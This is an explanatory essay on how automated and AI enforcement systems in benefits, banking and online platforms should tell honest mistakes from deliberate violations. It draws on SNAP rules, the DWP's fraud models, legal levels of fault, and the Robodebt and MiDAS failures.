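# How AI agents that enforce rules should tell honest mistakes from deliberate violations

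## Where AI systems enforce rules, and what they have to decide

Government agencies, online platforms and banks use software to find people who may have broken a rule, and in some places to act against them. Some of this software only compares records. Some uses machine learning, in which developers fit a program to past cases instead of writing the test by hand. The newest uses language models, AI systems trained on text that can read a case and write a judgment on it. Many of the people these systems flag have made a mistake, such as misreading a form or following bad advice from an official, while others broke the rule knowingly. Courts and inspectors have long had to tell the two apart, and agencies now give parts of that work to software.

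For example, a woman who works part time in a hotel laundry and receives food assistance might report earnings of $1,150 for March, while her employer's payroll record shows $1,420. A computer that compares the two figures would find a gap of $270.

Several things could have caused that gap, and the computer would show the same $270 in each case. The form asks for pay before tax, and she may have entered the amount that reached her bank account. A payroll clerk may have entered somebody else's overtime under her number. A caseworker may have wrongly told her that overtime did not count. Or she may have known that it counted and left it out because the full figure would have cut her benefit.

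### Whether, in what state of mind, and what then

An enforcer has to decide whether she broke the rule, what her state of mind was if she did, and what should happen as a result. The payroll comparison is evidence of whether she broke the rule, but it isn't conclusive because the employer's record may be the wrong one. It provides almost no evidence about her state of mind.

A violation is an act or omission that breaks a rule, whatever the person was thinking. An honest mistake is a violation by someone who did not know or intend that they were breaking the rule, though they may have been careless. The claimant made an honest mistake if she took "earnings" to mean take-home pay, but she committed a deliberate violation if she knew that the overtime counted and hid it. The law recognises degrees of fault between these, but the two extremes are enough to show what is at stake in how the agency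 responds. A correction undoes the effect of a violation without punishing anyone: the agency amends her record and perhaps recovers the overpaid benefit. If she received too much, she may owe a correction whatever the cause. A sanction is a burden, such as a fine or a disqualification, that the agency imposes because of fault. It presupposes that she was to blame, so an agency that treats her honest mistake, or the clerk's, as deliberate has accused her falsely.

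Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of the country's benefits, separates fraud from error when it reports overpayments. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) gives the department's estimates for 2025-26: £6.8 billion overpaid through fraud, £2.0 billion through claimant error, where the department believes there was no fraudulent intent, and £1.1 billion through official error, where a public body caused the mistake. By this classification, fraud accounted for more than two thirds of the overpaid money. That is some evidence against assuming that nearly all violations are innocent, but the figures measure money rather than the number of cases, and a few large frauds can outweigh many small mistakes.

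The fraud heading also includes cases where fraud has not been proven. The department puts a case there on "a suspicion of fraudulent intent", when it thinks the claimant should reasonably have understood how the information affected their entitlement. Some of these claimants may not have understood. Since 2018-19 the auditors have also objected that the department blames some claimants for failing to declare income from other benefits when its own records already showed that income.

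### The kinds of system, and how much each decides

Data matching is the simplest kind. A program compares two sets of records and lists the differences, as with the $270. It needs no machine learning and doesn't show why the figures differ. If nobody reads the list, an honest claimant can keep running up a debt. Britain's tax authority sends the DWP digital alerts about earnings, and Sir Peter Schofield, the DWP's most senior official, told a committee of the UK Parliament that the department now had the money to go through all of them and so stop many overpayments from building up.

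A risk score ranks people by how closely they resemble past cases. The DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official document from December 2025, describes one that has been used in some form since 2021. Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people of working age, and new claimants can ask for an advance before their first payment. Developers trained the model on the outcomes of earlier requests. It estimates the probability of fraud for each new request, and high-risk requests go to an employee who approves or declines them. The employee is not shown the score or told that a model referred the request, and the high-risk requests are mixed with a control group. These seem sensible ways to keep the employee from simply deferring to the model.

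The DWP reports that the model is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection. How many of the requests it picks are fraudulent depends on how common fraud is. If staff would find fraud in two of every hundred requests picked at random, they would find it in about six of every hundred the model picked, and the other 94 applicants would have done nothing wrong. The score also reflects what happened to similar applicants, including any mistakes earlier staff made, and contains no evidence about what a particular applicant knew.

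Text classifiers sort posts and messages into categories such as spam or harassment. A platform can automatically remove content based on the result. The words are often the same whether a user is making a threat or quoting one to report it.

A language model can read the whole case file. Given the laundry worker's pay stub, it might find that $1,150 is exactly her take-home pay and suggest that she misread the form. It is the only system discussed so far that can give a reasoned opinion on her state of mind, though that opinion may be wrong. An agent is a language model with tools that let it write to her, suspend her payments or refer her to investigators. If the agency lets it use those tools without approval, it settles all three matters by itself.

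Counsel, a magazine for barristers, uses "automated decision-making" for processes both with and without a human in the loop. The distinction is not always clear, because a system can affect people before a human decides anything. According to a news report, *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*, the DWP used to pause claims that its system flagged while officials investigated. It stopped doing this routinely after claimants and elected representatives complained. Officials made every final decision then, as now, but the flag alone was enough to stop payment while they investigated. For advances, the department now puts the median delay at one day for people whom the model flags and staff then approve.

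### Food assistance and the payment error rate

SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, is the clearest current case of pressure to adopt such tools. It helps roughly 36 million Americans buy food. States run it, and until now the federal government has paid for the benefits. But under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025, a state whose payment error rate is 6% or more will have to cover 5, 10 or 15% of its benefits, in most cases from as early as October 2027. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) put the national rate for fiscal 2025 at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion. Payments Dive reported that all but ten states were above 6%. Michigan, at roughly 9.5%, could owe an extra $320 million a year, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan's fraud fight evolves as criminals target SNAP with stolen identities*.

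The 10.62% error rate includes both honest mistakes and fraud, so a caseworker's typing slip counts in the same way as a forged pay stub. States review about 50,000 household files a year in total, and the USDA reviews about half of those again, according to Fox 5 NY. The reviewers count underpayments as well as overpayments, so part of the $10.1 billion is money that households should have received but did not. When USDA (2025) announced the previous year's rate, it described the figure as "not a measure of program fraud". Feeding America (2026), a hunger-relief charity, went further and attributed the rate to unintentional mistakes by state agencies. That is probably right for much of it, but the rate alone cannot show this because it does not separate errors by intent.

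The rate also excludes people whom a state wrongly turns away. The ACLU of Michigan's *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), a letter from the civil liberties group to the state's health department, argues that the law therefore rewards erring on the side of denial. For example, suppose a state pays out $100 million, $10 million of it in error, for a rate of 10%. It then refuses doubtful applications worth $10 million, half of which would have been paid in error and half of which was owed to eligible families. Payments fall to $90 million and errors to $5 million. The rate drops to 5.6%, which is under the threshold, and does not count the $5 million that eligible families lost. Federal reviewers measure wrongful denials separately, but the new cost-sharing does not depend on them.

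The pressure can have this effect even if no state intends it. Nevada's rate was about 6.5%, among the lowest in the country, and The Nevada Independent reported that missing the threshold would cost the state about $50 million a year. Nevada has responded by asking for proof of rent and utility costs, reviewing eligibility twice a year instead of once, and adding new technology. Each step may well catch errors, but the extra paperwork also gives eligible households more chances to miss a deadline.

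Michigan's health department has an AI tool that reads SNAP cases and flags discrepancies before the state pays. It runs on Google's Vertex AI platform, and the department says eligibility staff make every decision. *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (States Newsroom, 2026) reports how David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, described the tool to a state Senate subcommittee in March 2026. Knezek first said it would direct staff to the cases most likely to contain a payment error. Moments later he said, "we're able to target the ones that are most likely for fraud". These are different groups, since a payment error can be an honest mistake. The slip matters more in Michigan because the state's earlier unemployment system wrongly accused some 40,000 people of fraud.

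The tool's results so far are hard to judge. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* 17,500 reviews in three months and $150,000 in potential payment errors, or less than $9 a case. Michigan has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case wrongly. In July 2026 the ACLU of Michigan asked for the state's records on this and asked whether staff can see the tool's reasoning or only its output. A caseworker who sees only "discrepancy: $270" knows little more than that the case was flagged. Nevada has spent about $1 million on a system that gives potential errors a risk score, and says it has led to no wrongful denials or delays. West Virginia has bought the same product.

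### Britain's reviews, bank checks and platforms

In November 2026 the DWP was also testing an AI model that picks out Universal Credit claims for review, with staff to make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). In these Targeted Case Reviews, as the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains, a claim at risk of being incorrect may turn out to be too high, too low or fraudulent. Only 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024-25 were incorrect, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), so most of the people reviewed had claimed correctly. The reviews still saved an estimated £581 million over three years, more than the department had expected. The best argument for a better model is that it could both raise the savings and spare honest claimants a review.

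A minister told MPs in October 2026 that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). That is consistent with using a model that scores advances for fraud and sends them to an employee, but only because a payment check is not formally an investigation, a distinction that an applicant waiting for the money might not see.

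Under the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025, the DWP can send a bank an Eligibility Verification Notice, which requires the bank to search for accounts that receive a benefit and appear to break that benefit's conditions, such as the limit on savings. The department does not get access to full bank statements (IBTimes UK, *Can the DWP See Your Bank Statements?*, 2026). Like other data matching, the search can find a balance over the limit but can't show whether the claimant is hiding an inheritance or holding money for a relative.

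Online platforms let machines act alone far more often than benefit agencies do. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote in January 2025 that the company had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. He announced that Meta would keep scanning automatically for illegal and severe violations but wait for user reports about lesser ones. Meta had also begun using language models as a second check before some removals. Kaplan's estimate counts removals of items that may have broken no rule, so it would not include posts that broke a rule through an honest mistake.

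### Errors in both directions

An enforcer who accepts every explanation lets deliberate violators keep what they took and gives others a reason to try. Benefit systems attract organised crime as well as individual cheats. Under-declared earnings, which the $270 might be, are a substantial part of Universal Credit fraud. The National Audit Office found that a fall in earnings-related fraud accounts for most of the drop in the benefit's overpayment rate in 2025-26, from 9.7% to 8.5% of spending.

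Suspicion can do harm well before any accusation. Pring (2026), in *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit*, describes a 64-year-old in Bristol, "Jane", whose claim the DWP reviewed repeatedly from August 2024. The first review ended with a demand for nearly £2,000. An independent examiner later found that the department had given her wrong advice about her service charges. By then the distress of the review had led her to attempt suicide. The department knew this, and opened another review within three months and another in November 2026. This is one woman's account, although the examiner upheld two of her complaints and the department has apologised. Nothing in it suggests that a model chose her claim or that anyone charged her with fraud. The review process itself harmed her, and the DWP's new model would send people into that same process.

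Some errors leave claimants with too little money from the start. The National Audit Office puts official underpayments at £1.2 billion for 2025-26, and claimants missed out on a further £3.7 billion because of their own mistakes. If the laundry worker had reported earning $1,420 when her employer paid her $1,150, the same comparison of records would have shown the same $270 gap, but her benefit would have been too low. Whether anyone then corrects the underpayment depends on what the agency built the system to look for.

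## Deciding which state of mind a rule should punish

Whether an agency should punish the laundry worker for under-reporting her pay by $270 depends on what she was thinking when she filled in the form and on which states of mind the rule punishes. Some rules punish only people who meant to deceive. Others also punish careless people, and a few punish anyone who does the forbidden act. An investigator or AI agent that looks for "intent" without knowing which kind of rule it is enforcing may collect the wrong evidence.

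In law, *mens rea* is the guilty state of mind that an offence requires. The best-known list of its forms is in section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute completed in 1962. The template is not itself law, but thirty-four US states have adopted it or drawn heavily on it, according to *The Language of Mens Rea* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2014).

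### Four levels of fault, and none

In each version below, the payroll record is right and the claimant entered her take-home pay where the form asked for pay before tax. The versions differ only in what she knew.

She acts purposely if getting the extra benefit is her "conscious object". She knows the form asks for the larger figure and enters the smaller one to stop her benefit from falling.

She acts knowingly if she is aware that the figure is false and practically certain that the agency will overpay her, even though her aim is something else, such as hiding her earnings from her brother, who opens the post. Under the Code, purpose and knowledge differ mainly in how they treat results such as the overpayment. For an existing fact, such as whether the figure is wrong, awareness is enough for both.

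Recklessness means consciously disregarding a "substantial and unjustifiable risk". The claimant is reckless if she half remembers a letter about reporting pay before tax, thinks it may well apply to her, and sends the form without checking.

Negligence involves the same kind of risk, but she doesn't notice it, though she should. The words "before tax" are printed above the box, but she doesn't read them. The Code requires a "gross deviation" from the care a reasonable person would take, so a small slip at the end of a night shift may not count as negligence.

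In the last version, a caseworker told her to enter her take-home pay. She took reasonable care, so she would not break a rule that requires fault of any kind. She would be liable only under strict liability, which requires the act alone. The Code allows strict liability for minor offences, and for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly intended it, but an offence without fault generally drops to the lowest grade.

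A person who meets a higher level also meets every lower one, so a rule against reckless misreporting covers the claimant who lied on purpose. If a statute names no level, the Code requires at least recklessness, so carelessness alone is not enough for a conviction.

The purposeful and the knowing claimant committed deliberate violations if they also knew the rules forbade what they did. The negligent claimant and the one the caseworker misled made honest mistakes. The reckless claimant fits neither description well, because she did not know her figure was wrong but saw that it might be. An agency whose software offers only "fraud" and "error" has to choose one of those labels for her.

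### Wilful blindness

People sometimes avoid knowledge on purpose. The claimant might get a letter from the agency headed "Are you reporting your pay correctly?" and leave it sealed so that she can later say she never knew. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers on criminal liability, calls this wilful blindness and notes that prosecutors can sometimes use it to establish a guilty state of mind. The Code has a rule with a similar effect. Someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it does not exist.

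That exception protects some honest people. A claimant who leaves the letter unopened because she is sure she filled in the form correctly does not have knowledge, though she may be careless. The unopened letter alone does not show whether she was sure or suspected a mistake and avoided confirming it.

### Mistakes about facts and mistakes about rules

A claimant who misreads her payslip and thinks she earned $1,150 before tax has made a mistake of fact. If she reads the payslip correctly but misunderstands the rules, she has made a mistake of law. Under section 2.04 of the Code, either mistake is a defence if it rules out the state of mind that the offence requires. For example, a claimant who believes that "earnings" means take-home pay thinks her answer is true, so she has not knowingly given a false figure. She could still be guilty of an offence that requires only negligence if her misreading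 was grossly careless.

Not knowing that something is an offence is usually no defence. The Code does not excuse her if she knows her answer is false but thinks the law doesn't punish small understatements. It makes exceptions where nobody had published the law or otherwise made it reasonably available, and where she reasonably relied on an official statement of the law that later proved wrong. She has to prove either defence herself. The second exception covers formal sources such as statutes, court decisions and official interpretations, so a caseworker's remark on the telephone might not qualify, but it would still be evidence that she believed her answer was true.

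According to Just Security, most ordinary criminal statutes require that the defendant acted "knowingly", meaning with awareness of the relevant facts. Some regulatory statutes, in areas such as export controls, require that the defendant acted "willfully" and knew that the conduct was unlawful. Under the Model Penal Code, however, acting knowingly is normally enough to count as acting willfully. An AI agent that finds "willful" in a rulebook therefore can't tell from the word alone whether it covers someone who had never heard of the rule. Benefit reporting rules and platform policies are long and change often, so people can know what they did without knowing that a rule forbade it. Where the penalty is serious, it seems better to read "willful" in these rules as requiring knowledge of the rule.

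### SNAP's three categories

Administrative agencies seldom use all four levels. SNAP, for example, sorts overpayments into three categories, according to the rules in force in August 2026 in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations.

An intentional program violation means intentionally making a false or misleading statement, hiding facts, or breaking SNAP's rules to get, use or sell benefits. An inadvertent household error is an overpayment that results from "a misunderstanding or unintended error" by the household. An agency error is an overpayment that the state caused by something it did or failed to do.

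| | Intentional program violation | Inadvertent household error | Agency error |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state needs to show | Clear and convincing evidence that the person committed the violation and intended to | An overpayment that the household caused; no finding of fault | An overpayment that the state caused |
| Disqualification | 12 months, then 24 months, then permanent | None | None |
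| Period the debt covers | Back to the first month of the violation, up to six years | At least 12 months, up to six years | At least 12 months, up to six years |
| Most the state can deduct from the monthly benefit without consent | 20% or $20, whichever is greater | 10% or $10, whichever is greater | 10% or $10, whichever is greater |
| Share of recovered money the state keeps | 35% | 20%, or 35% if it comes out of unemployment benefit | Nothing |

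"Clear and convincing" is a demanding standard of proof, though lower than the one for a criminal conviction. Some violations carry longer bans, such as ten years for lying about identity or address to collect benefits twice. The state disqualifies only the person who committed the violation, but the household has to repay the money.

A state can disqualify someone from SNAP after a hearing or a court decision. It can also let the accused waive the right to a hearing, and the ban then applies even though no official has found intent. In guidance written when SNAP was still the Food Stamp Program, the USDA Food and Nutrition Service told states not to offer this waiver unless the investigator would be willing to take the evidence before a hearing official. Without that limit, a state could use the waiver to get bans in its weakest cases.

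The purposeful claimant and the knowing claimant both fit the intentional category, since each gave a figure she knew to be false. If a caseworker's advice caused the mistake, the overpayment is an agency error. The regulations have no separate category for recklessness. As they are worded, the claimant who suspected that she should report pay before tax but didn't check falls under unintended household error, as does the one who never read the instructions.

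That middle category also includes people the state suspects of lying. Under the eCFR rules, if a state suspects an intentional violation but does not pursue it, it must recover the money as an inadvertent household error. Britain's DWP does roughly the opposite in its statistics, counting some unproven suspicions as fraud, so neither agency's "error" and "fraud" labels reliably show what people were thinking.

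Other rules punish different states of mind. Under the eCFR's *Basis for civil penalties and assessments*, the USDA can also impose civil penalties on a person who makes a claim that they know or have "reason to know" is false. In the 1986 statute behind these penalties, Congress defined "reason to know" as actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard, so negligence is not enough. A reckless claimant, who falls outside SNAP's intentional category, could meet that definition.

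States have a financial interest in how they classify a case, as the last row of the table shows. A state that recovers a $1,000 debt keeps $350 if it establishes an intentional violation, $200 if it attributes the debt to a household's innocent mistake, and nothing if it admits its own mistake. States evidently still admit many mistakes. Plata-Nino (2026), in *Food Insecurity, SNAP Program Integrity, and the Need for Evidence-Based Oversight*, testimony to a US House subcommittee for the anti-hunger group Food Research & Action Center, cites federal data attributing more than half of overpayments in fiscal 2023 to agency error. But a state that builds a system to classify these debts should not reward it for the money it brings in.

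### Whether people can tell the levels apart

Four levels are of little use if the people who apply them cannot tell them apart. In *Sorting Guilty Minds*, Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011) tested whether people can, using online experiments with 1,326 American adults. They wrote thirty short stories in which a man named John does something that causes harm, such as leaving planks on a bike trail where two cyclists then crash. Each story had five versions, one for each level of fault and one in which John was blameless, and only the middle sentence changed. Each participant read only one version of each story. Participants in earlier studies had seen all the versions of a story together, which made the differences obvious.

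In one experiment, 201 participants read stories about a man named John and, with the legal definitions in front of them, picked the one that matched his state of mind. They were right for 88% of the blameless stories and 78% of the purposeful ones, but for only 50% of the knowing, 48% of the negligent and 40% of the reckless ones. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time. Nine criminal law professors sorted all 150 versions of the stories and were right 84% of the time, so trained readers could usually tell the categories apart.

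Other participants rated how much John deserved to be punished, from 0 to 9. Even without definitions, they punished purposeful harm most, negligent harm much less and blameless harm least. But their ratings for knowing and reckless harm differed significantly in only six of the thirty stories, and in one of those six they punished the reckless John more. Neither reading the definitions nor practising with them made much difference.

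Ginther and colleagues tested more than 1,600 further participants in a follow-up study. Clearer wording helped people recognise recklessness, but knowing and reckless conduct remained the hardest to identify, and participants still punished them alike. The researchers suggest that people see no clear moral difference between the two, at least when the question is about causing a harmful result.

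They also describe a 2012 study by Pam Mueller, Lawrence Solan and John Darley, in which a worker suffers an electric shock during an emergency repair. When the employer had thought there was only a 3% chance of injury, 35% of participants still said he had caused the injury intentionally. Anyone who judges a case after seeing the damage may therefore be too ready to call it intentional.

These results transfer only partly to a benefit form. Shen and colleagues tested whether people could judge what John knew about the harm he would cause. The laundry worker's case depends on knowledge of existing facts, such as whether a reported figure is false, which they did not test. They also told participants almost outright what John was thinking, with phrases like "practically certain", whereas a caseworker has a form and a payslip. So the 88% and 78% show that people understand the categories at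 the two ends, but not that they can detect them in a real file.

This research is still sparse. *Decoding Guilty Minds* (2018), a later study in this line of work, noted that few experiments had looked at how potential jurors attribute states of mind under established legal rules. In *Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain*, Jones, Montague and Yaffe report a brain-imaging experiment which found that knowing and reckless states differ in the brain. The legal distinction may therefore reflect a real difference, but a benefits office can't use brain scans to check a claimant's state of mind as she fills in a form.

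### The case for ignoring intent

An enforcer might prefer to ignore state of mind, because nobody can observe what a claimant was thinking. If "I misread the form" always works as an excuse, dishonest claimants will learn to use it, and articulate ones will be the most convincing. The harm is also the same either way. A programme loses the same money whether or not the claimant lied, and a baby in a recalled cot is in the same danger whether or not the seller knew about the recall.

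Courts routinely infer intent from circumstances, so a rule can take intent into account even though nobody can see it. A more serious problem is that people can feign innocence. A rule that ignored intent would punish the liars who now escape, but it would also punish everyone whose excuse was true. Whether that is justified depends on how many excuses are false and how many are true, how well the enforcer can test them, and how severe the penalty is. It may well be justified for a small parking fine, but it is much harder to defend when the penalty is a year without food assistance.

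The point about victims is correct, but it only supports repairing the harm. An enforcer can require a correction based on the act alone and keep sanctions for people at fault. This idea is very old. Shen and colleagues quote a rule from Hammurabi's Code under which a man who wounded another in a quarrel had to swear that he had not done it "wittingly", and pay the physicians. SNAP follows a similar principle. The Colorado Department of Human Services' *Colorado SNAP Claims Handbook* (2025) requires staff to set up a claim for benefits overissued "for any reason", subject to certain thresholds, so they can recover the money without deciding whether anyone lied.

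Correction alone would be too weak against deliberate violations. If a state caught one false report in four and only took the money back, a person who lied every month would keep three quarters of the gain. Sanctions are needed to make lying unprofitable, but they aren't needed for that purpose against honest claimants, who weren't trying to profit from a false report.

The separation fails when the correction itself does serious harm. SNAP normally disregards a fifth of earnings and then reduces the benefit by about 30 cents for each remaining dollar. Leaving aside housing costs, the claimant's benefit would have fallen by about $65 a month if she had reported the $270. But the eCFR rules remove the one-fifth deduction when a household fails to report earnings on time, so she would owe $81 for each month. This applies even if her mistake was honest, unless the agency caused it. The extra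 $16 a month is in effect a penalty, although the state did not have to show fault.

Over a year the debt would come to $972. According to Plata-Nino, the average SNAP household in fiscal 2024 received $341 a month in benefits and had $551 in monthly income after the programme's deductions. If the household repaid 10% of that benefit, or $34 a month, it would need 29 months to clear the debt. States may reduce a debt if a household's circumstances will keep it from repaying within three years, but this household would finish before then. Every adult who lived in the household at the time is liable, including any who never saw the form.

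Some of these debts are still fair to collect. A household that can afford to return money it was never owed has no strong claim to keep it, even if it did nothing wrong. But for a family that is short of food, losing a tenth of its assistance for more than two years may be worse than a moderate fine. Other corrections do permanent damage. If a platform wrongly removes a candidate's post the day before an election, restoring it a week later does not help much.

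An operator should therefore classify a measure by its effect on the person, whatever the rulebook calls it. If a correction takes more from the person than they gained from the violation, or causes hardship that nobody can reverse, the operator should require some fault before imposing it or make it milder, for example by allowing smaller instalments or a waiver.

### When the rule says nothing about intent

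Many rules don't specify a state of mind. An online marketplace might want an AI agent to enforce a rule that consists only of the sentence "Sellers may not list recalled products." A seller has listed a cot that the manufacturer recalled last week. Before the agent handles any cases, the operator could decide which state of mind the rule should punish, as follows.

1. Check whether a definition, another of the marketplace's policies or a law that binds it already sets the level of fault. Do not treat silence as a decision to punish everyone. Under the Code, an offence outside the category of minor ones needs a plain legislative purpose before it can do without fault.

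2. List everything the agent can do to a seller and sort the list by effect. Taking down the listing is a correction, and the agent can do it as soon as it has confirmed the recall. Suspending her account or keeping her earnings is a sanction. If freezing her balance during a review would leave her unable to pay rent, treat that as a sanction too.

3. Require at least recklessness for any sanction. The seller must have known about the recall, or have seen a serious risk of one and gone ahead anyway. If the operator wants to punish careless sellers as well, because the danger to children is grave and checking is easy, it should say so in the published rule and keep the penalty light.

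4. Avoid making a large difference in penalty depend on whether she knew or was reckless, since that is the line people find hardest to draw. The takedown notice can explain the recall and the rule. If she reads it and lists the cot again, the operator has much better evidence for a severe sanction than it had the first time.

5. Decide how to treat a seller who knew about the recall but thought the rule applied only to shops. If the rule is technical or new, a reasonable misunderstanding should prevent a sanction. If the marketplace's own help page misled her, she should not receive one at all.

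6. Let the agent answer that it cannot establish her state of mind. The listing still comes down, and there is no sanction. The operator should record the case as undetermined, so that nobody later counts it as either fraud or an honest mistake.

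## Checking that a violation took place and who caused it

The laundry worker's report may have been correct if the payroll clerk made the mistake. Before asking whether the worker lied, an enforcer has to find out whether the discrepancy is real and, if so, whether she, the agency or someone else caused it.

Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands all ran benefit programmes that skipped these checks, and inquiries, audits and lawsuits have documented the results. In Australia, a calculation showed debts that people did not owe. Michigan's computer treated discrepancies as fraud. Dutch officials often found real mistakes but reclaimed a whole year's benefits for small ones.

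### How averaging creates a false debt

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight depends on the amount they report. The tax office records what each employer paid a person over a year or part of a year. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government automatically compared the two records in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. To make them comparable, it spread the tax office's figure evenly across the fortnights in that period.

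For example, suppose a man earns A$1,600 a fortnight at a warehouse for the first half of the tax year. He then loses the job, claims a benefit of A$550 a fortnight for the second half, and truthfully reports no earnings. To keep the sums simple, assume the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$150 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
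| What he earned | $1,600 | $0 |
| Benefit he received | None | $550 |
| Earnings after averaging | $800 | $800 |
| Benefit due on the averaged earnings | Not on benefit | $225 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | $325 |

His employer reported $20,800 for the year and did not say when he left. Victoria Legal Aid's *Statement of agreed facts* describes a method in which officials multiplied the year's total by the share of the year that the person spent on benefit. He spent half the year on benefit, so the method gives $10,400, or $800 for each of those 13 fortnights. With an overpayment of $325 per fortnight, the calculated debt is $4,225, or $4,647.50 with a 10% penalty, although he owes nothing.

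The tax office's total was correct. The debt came entirely from the assumption that he had earned the money evenly, and there would have been no debt if the employer had given the date he left. Averaging does no harm to someone on the same wage all year, but many people on income support have irregular work. Students are especially at risk because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide, as a researcher who reported to the later public inquiry explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

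That inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), found that the government had removed the steps that used to catch such errors. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, compliance officers previously examined the file, talked to the recipient and used their legal powers to get information from employers. They averaged income only in limited circumstances, often when the recipient agreed the result was accurate. They reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies for each year. The new scheme started with 866,857 possible overpayments from three years, and its designers wanted as little human involvement as possible.

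Under Robodebt, a recipient had to go online and explain the discrepancy. If they did not respond or their answer was incomplete, the system filled in the missing information with averaged tax data, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman described in 2017. Recipients then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier that nobody had told them to keep. The department deducted repayments from people's current benefits, hired debt collectors and seized tax refunds.

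The penalty was also a problem, because the department could lawfully charge it only if the person had failed to report a change in income. Internal legal advice seems to have been based on the assumption that an averaged debt proved this failure. The Royal Commission called that assumption "extraordinary". The warehouse worker owed nothing and had committed no violation, but the department would have treated his averaged debt as proof that he had failed to report a change in income.

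According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. The government had no proper basis for these debts, but some of the people had in fact been overpaid. The court counted about 13,000 people who owed a genuine debt but had paid more than its true amount. Others in the lawsuit had debts that officials had calculated from payslips and bank statements, and the court thought their claims against the government were weak.

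The department's own pilot had suggested that about 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging. By the end of 2016 there was also public criticism. The Ombudsman investigated and concluded in April 2017 that the system complied with the law, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled him. The practice ended only after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of it did not comply with social security law, a doubt government lawyers had raised in 2014.

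The government promised to cancel the debts and refund the money, and it paid a further $112 million under the 2021 settlement. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the Federal Court approved another $475 million in compensation in June 2026. Many of those payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027, more than a decade after the scheme began. AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the government's total cost at more than $2.4 billion, over three times what it had collected.

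### When the mistake is real but the period is unclear

A person can make a genuine reporting mistake and still face a debt of uncertain size. In the High Court of Australia case *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026), the claimant received youth allowance while he worked casually at a grocery store. He had to report his gross earnings for each benefit fortnight, but he consistently reported the net pay on his last two weekly payslips. The laundry worker may have made the same mistake.

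He had caused the discrepancy himself, but how much he owed was still unclear. His pay weeks ran from Monday to Sunday and did not line up with the benefit fortnights. His payslips also did not show which days he had worked, so when a pay week straddled two fortnights, officials could not tell how much of that week's pay he had earned in each.

Until December 2020 the agency commonly dealt with this by dividing the pay evenly between fortnights, a practice known as income apportionment. The Department of Social Services (2026) now acknowledges that this may have made debts too high or too low. The court took a different approach in *Chaplin*, though the claimant lost his appeal. As TheLawyerMag's *High Court clarifies income apportionment rules in youth allowance debt case* explains, officials must count income in the earliest fortnight in which they can be satisfied that the person earned,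 derived or received it. If they can't tell when the person earned the money, they use the fortnight in which the person received it. This rule has the advantage of relying on a date somebody can check.

### From a discrepancy to an accusation of fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. According to an advocacy group that States Newsroom cites, the system flagged any discrepancy, however minor, as fraud, and the claimant had ten days to respond. It also averaged a claimant's income instead of looking at individual pay cheques, so it could create discrepancies much as Australia's Robodebt did. Australia treated these discrepancies as debts and added a 10% penalty, while Michigan treated them as fraud and demanded roughly five times what it had paid in benefits.

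The state later acknowledged that no human had double-checked the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan. In April 2016 the state auditor also found that the agency had failed to give many claimants proper notice of the accusations in 2014, so they could not appeal in time (Open Minds, *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017). A claimant's failure to respond is not evidence of fraud if she never received the notice.

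MiDAS accused more than 40,000 people of fraud in its first two years. The best-known figure about it is that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) traces this figure to a state review of some of the 53,633 fraud cases that MiDAS flagged between late 2013 and mid-2015, and WCMU's *State Supreme Court to hear case involving thousands of Michigan residents* (2018) calls it an internal review. States Newsroom attributes the figure to the state auditor's review of 22,000 cases, but it probably confuses two different findings. Open Minds reported that the auditor found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. The auditor's figure can't be applied to everyone MiDAS accused, because people who appeal probably have better cases than people who don't.

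Other reviews overturned fewer findings. In May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that the agency had reversed 47.5% of the cases it had reviewed so far that year from a group of about 28,000. By August, the agency had reviewed more than 62,000 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. It reversed about 44,000 (70%), according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

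The 70% figure is safer to quote for the whole programme because it covers far more cases. It is still a terrible result, although the agency stood by about 18,000 accusations. A reversal also does not show that the person had received the right amount, since some people may have made an honest mistake and still owed a correction.

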